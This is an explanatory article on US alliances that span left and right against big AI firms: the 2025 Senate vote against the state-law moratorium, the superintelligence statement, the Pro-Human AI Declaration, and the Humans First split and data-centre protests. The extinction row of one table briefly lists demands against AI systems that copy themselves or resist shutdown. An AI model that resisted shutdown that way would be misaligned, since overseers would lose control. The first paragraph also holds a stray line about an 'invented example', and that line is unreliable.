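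Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who backed the moratorium, tried to split the opposition. According to Inside Privacy, he offered Blackburn a five-year version that exempted certain state laws, and she accepted. In the invented example, an exemption for child-protection laws won over the populists. Cruz's offer nearly worked, but Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage and she abandoned the deal. She and Cantwell then proposed an amendment removing the moratorium, and the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

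The margin makes the alliance look bigger than it was. Cruz supported the amendment once his deal had collapsed, as *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports, and other senators probably didn't want to be on the losing side either. The amendment needed 51 votes, and Democrats and their allies had 47. Woolf names three Republicans who rebelled (Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson), and Blackburn and Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the amendment, bring the total to 52. So neither party's opponents of the moratorium could have removed it alone, and Bannon's pressure on one senator may have mattered more than a great deal of lobbying by groups that only Democrats listen to.

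The same opponents came together again when the idea returned in November 2025, first as a possible addition to the annual defence bill. A right-leaning think-tank executive quoted in NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* expected more "horseshoe" coalitions, in which the two ends of politics join forces. Congress again declined to act. Trump then issued his executive order against state AI laws, a step that needed no Senate vote, and the administration later proposed a national framework that would restrict the states.

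Blackburn's objection was also conditional. She said Congress shouldn't block state laws "until" it had passed national ones on children's online safety and privacy, so she might vote for a future override that included those laws. Some of her allies in July 2025 would oppose that bill.

### Two statements

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, also organised the next two joint texts. The first, released on 22 October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that companies can develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

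The statement's signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. By the end of the month it had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The signatories' explanations of what they had signed don't quite match. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary, which suggests that proof of safety wouldn't satisfy him. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes money from ads, but companies can build such AI without superintelligence. Russell and Moore could easily end up on opposite sides if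 scientists announced they had solved the safety problem.

The two conditions helped make the statement popular. In the institute's poll, 30% of American adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% thought that developers should wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports. Leaving out the conditions would probably have lost much of the second group. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

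Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House, objected most to the statement's conditions. He said he would have stayed silent about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he couldn't see how researchers could do the work needed to meet the condition "until proven safe". He also argued that enforcing the prohibition worldwide would take a global body with dangerous powers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the replies. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to enforce. The exchange shows why the statement left out the details, since people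 who agreed with the aim were already arguing about how to enforce it.

Tegmark offered the statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none of them signed. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which proposed no policy. Several of the companies had said they aimed to build superintelligence, so signing would have meant calling for a ban on their own plans. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign. According to Tegmark, another employee of a leading company said he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. The alliance therefore lost the executives by adding a remedy to the warning. Their absence may have made it easier for Bannon and others who attack technology billionaires to join.

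The institute didn't involve the companies in the second text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that the organisers left them out deliberately because they had seen companies dominate earlier meetings. About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 to finish the declaration, and few knew beforehand who else was coming. They agreed surprisingly fast, and even the least popular position had the support of 94% of them.

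On 4 March the institute published the declaration, which contains 33 principles. Everyone in the room could find their own concern in it, but the principles are much more specific on some subjects than on others.

| Account of harm | What the declaration asks for |
|---|---|
| Extinction | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees, off-switches, and no systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown |
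| Surveillance | Rights to see, correct and delete personal data, including data used for training |
| Corporate power | No monopolies or bailouts, and criminal penalties for some executives |
| Jobs | Broadly shared prosperity, and democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work |

The row on jobs contains no instructions for employers. The principles don't mention wages, layoffs, unions or data centres, perhaps because a union and a conservative family group would have disagreed about them. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, attached a note that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they become policy. The AFL-CIO's technology institute signed but the federation did not, and the Future of Life Institute had to correct its first list of signatories.

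In spring 2026, 40 organisations asked Congress in a letter to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the signatories included the AFL-CIO and the Service Employees International Union, along with two groups that campaign on AI safety, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute joined them after the letter had gone to Congress. The letter is written on labour's terms. It covers discrimination, privacy and economic security at work, and asks Congress to let states pass stronger laws of their own, but doesn't mention extinction or a pause. The safety groups had all defended state laws before, and may have wanted the unions' help in doing so again. The letter endorses no particular bill, so it doesn't show whether the unions would back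 a safety law in return.

### From a declaration to a stage

Joint action followed the declaration slowly. The Future of Life Institute ran an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, but that was one organisation's project. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in April that the safety movement's new allies didn't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both appeared at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, which was meant to push Congress to move faster (Javaid, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*). Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was also due to take part (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Sanders and Bannon agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is too slow (Barrett, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*).

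That is agreement on a direction, but the bill that Sanders and Greg Casar announced the same month went further than the statement Bannon had signed. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, while the statement sets out when a ban could end. Sanders and Casar are both on the left. A Republican co-sponsor or an endorsement from Bannon would be better evidence than a shared stage that the alliance could support a law.

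### A movement with two wings

Humans First required much more of its members, who had to share staff, money and a name. The idea began with Joe Allen, a writer and former correspondent on Bannon's *War Room* podcast. Allen objects to "transhumanism", the hope of overcoming human limits with technology, which he considers a threat to society and especially troubling for Christians. He doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity, but he thought the safety movement's warnings could inspire a popular movement, and in 2025 he discussed one with the leaders of the Center for AI Safety.

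Two people from the center incorporated the organisation in January 2026, and the center lent it money to start, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. It launched publicly in March with one coalition for the left and one for the right. Alexander McCoy, a climate campaigner who had organised events for Kamala Harris, led the left coalition. Amy Kremer, an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, led the right coalition. She had also helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

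The wings shared one main demand, that politicians pledge to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors. The pledge suited a mixed group because it blamed the companies without requiring agreement on any AI law. At a meeting in a Manhattan church that month, people talked about jobs, electricity prices, chatbots used as therapists and concentrated wealth, and organisers also raised the possibility that AI could kill everyone. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that close to 75 people attended.

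A conflict between the surveillance and child-safety frames was already visible. Spitfire News reports that nearly everyone in the church raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance. Yet Humans First also supported a Florida bill, proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis, that would require a parent's consent before children could open accounts with chatbot companions. Enforcing it would probably mean checking everyone's age, and the bill's opponents included people who object to age checks and digital IDs. The organisers mentioned the bill only briefly in New York, and Allen dismissed the objection when the reporter raised it.

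During the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, shared an essay attacking Humans First. His post drew more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was developing advanced models, called the essay's contents "troubling". In the essay, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued that the group was created by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, many of whom worry about AI. He said they wanted to persuade conservatives to support AI regulation, which critics call "astroturf", or a fake grassroots campaign.

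The connection was real, though it proves less than Schachtel claimed. The Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation rooted in effective altruism and financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Allen said nobody had recruited him as a stooge, and he had criticised AI for years. The center denied planting conservatives in the group on behalf of effective altruists.

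### The split

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with an "America First" AI policy and Kremer as its chair. The left-wing coalition was to become a separate organisation. McCoy worked on the separation and then left. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left because of the split.

In *From effective altruists to MAGA* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Kremer said the cross-party group had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right work differently and "our lexicon is different". The two sides do describe AI differently. Her relaunch announcement attacked "Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump", which would have put off the audience at the church in Manhattan. But the group had already got round this problem by keeping the two wings' work separate. Kremer's team had worked in Florida,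 while the speakers in New York all came from the left and Allen sat at the back. The difference in language is therefore a better explanation for the group having two wings than for their being unable to share an organisation.

Party loyalty is a better explanation. Kremer told Transformer that the two sides disagreed about Trump and Harris, and that a movement's leaders can't achieve anything unless its members trust them. A Trump supporter might agree with McCoy about AI and still see her work with a Harris organiser as a betrayal, even if the two leaders trusted each other.

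The loan from the Center for AI Safety mattered because it gave opponents something to attack. It doesn't explain the split by itself, since it was in place both before and after. In August Kremer still hadn't repaid it and wouldn't say how large it was.

Transformer concludes that those attacks seem to have played a significant role, and the timing fits. The attacks came from people close to the president, and Trump tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. If the relaunch was meant to stop them, it failed. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* still criticised Humans First for its links to left-wing activists and for using a fundraising and organising platform built for progressives. In August, a source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence at the White House.

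Outside pressure and party loyalty probably reinforced each other. An accusation of working with the left can only hurt a leader whose followers care about it. Sacks had nothing comparable to use against the progressives, who would hardly have minded his disapproval. The published explanations come mostly from Kremer and Allen, and McCoy's side might have stressed something else. None of them mentions a disagreement over which AI policies to support, the first cause one would look for if coalitions are based on shared beliefs, as some theories hold.

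Comparing Humans First with the earlier alliances doesn't settle what broke it, because they differed in several ways at once.

| Alliance | What partners had to do | Main demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the 2025 override | Vote or lobby against it | Keep state AI laws | Won in Congress twice, then faced an executive order |
| October 2025 statement | Sign | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and wanted | Almost 65,000 signatures in about a week |
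| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Sign, and in some cases meet | 33 principles | Joint event six months later |
| Humans First | Share an organisation | Refuse AI companies' money | Split within about two months of its launch |

Closer partnerships did worse, but Humans First also faced the most personal attacks and had the least time to build trust. The cases also aren't independent. Bannon fought the override and signed both statements, Allen went to New Orleans and signed the declaration for Humans First, and the Future of Life Institute organised both statements. One network's habits and contacts could account for much of the pattern. Reporters also tend to cover alliances between famous enemies and seldom cover failed attempts to form one.

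### The same demand in a different accent

Despite the split, the two sides wanted the same policies. In May, Humans First organised a letter in which more than 60 allies of Trump, including Bannon, asked him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter compares such models to nuclear systems and aviation and warns that they could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure.

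Those are the safety movement's arguments, and mandatory testing is one of its central demands. The rest of the letter is nationalist. The signatories blame "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, and they appeal to American strength. A progressive group could have made the same demand in its own letter while blaming someone else, and neither group would have needed to know about the other. This may be the easiest way for groups to cooperate when their followers distrust each other. But if the White House offered one group a deal, nobody could bargain for both.

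Humans First then turned to data centres. It held a national day of protest in July and a September bus tour, called the "AI Data Center Revolt", through states with important midterm races. According to Parks (2026) in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*, the tour's message was that residents pay for infrastructure that benefits rich companies. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, notes that Kremer belongs to the Republican National Committee, so the tour embarrassed her own party's candidates. The extinction account persisted. In October the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»* (2026), described MAGA activists protesting against superintelligence outside data centres and company headquarters.

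Data centres gave Kremer's supporters a local target, but opposing them also lost her some conservative support. Free-market Republicans disliked the protests, and liberals came to them with anti-Trump signs. Humans First spokesman Chris Barron replied in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* that MAGA had always grown by converting people. The group had separated from the left in April, but by July it was protesting alongside the left again.

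### Neighbours at the same protest

Local opponents of data centres have had less trouble working across party lines. Chow and Booth describe nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists in Virginia who met to oppose the data centres there. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched in July against a data centre planned by CoreWeave. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who had problems with both parties.

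The Kenilworth march was part of the Humans First day of protest, so it tested the alliance directly. Some progressives had emailed the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, with concerns about the group's conservative politics. She dismissed their concerns and told a reporter at the protest that her focus was on opposing the data centre. She did not know that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally until a journalist told her that day. Few of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

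So the neighbours cooperated partly because they didn't know or care who their national partners were. They had no shared budget or spokesman to argue about, and they could all see what they were trying to stop. They also only had to agree until the planning decision, which had a set date. The national organisation couldn't keep left and right together under one name, but it could still bring people from both sides to the same street. However, a crowd of 30 that includes both parties is weak evidence about a town, and the number of progressives who stayed at home is unknown.

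Agreement gets harder, even within one party, when officials turn the demands of data-centre protesters into law. New York became the first state to impose a data-centre moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, ordered a one-year pause after working with Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator. Gonzalez had wanted three years, and by August she was touring the state, including Republican areas, to press Hochul to sign a bill extending the pause.
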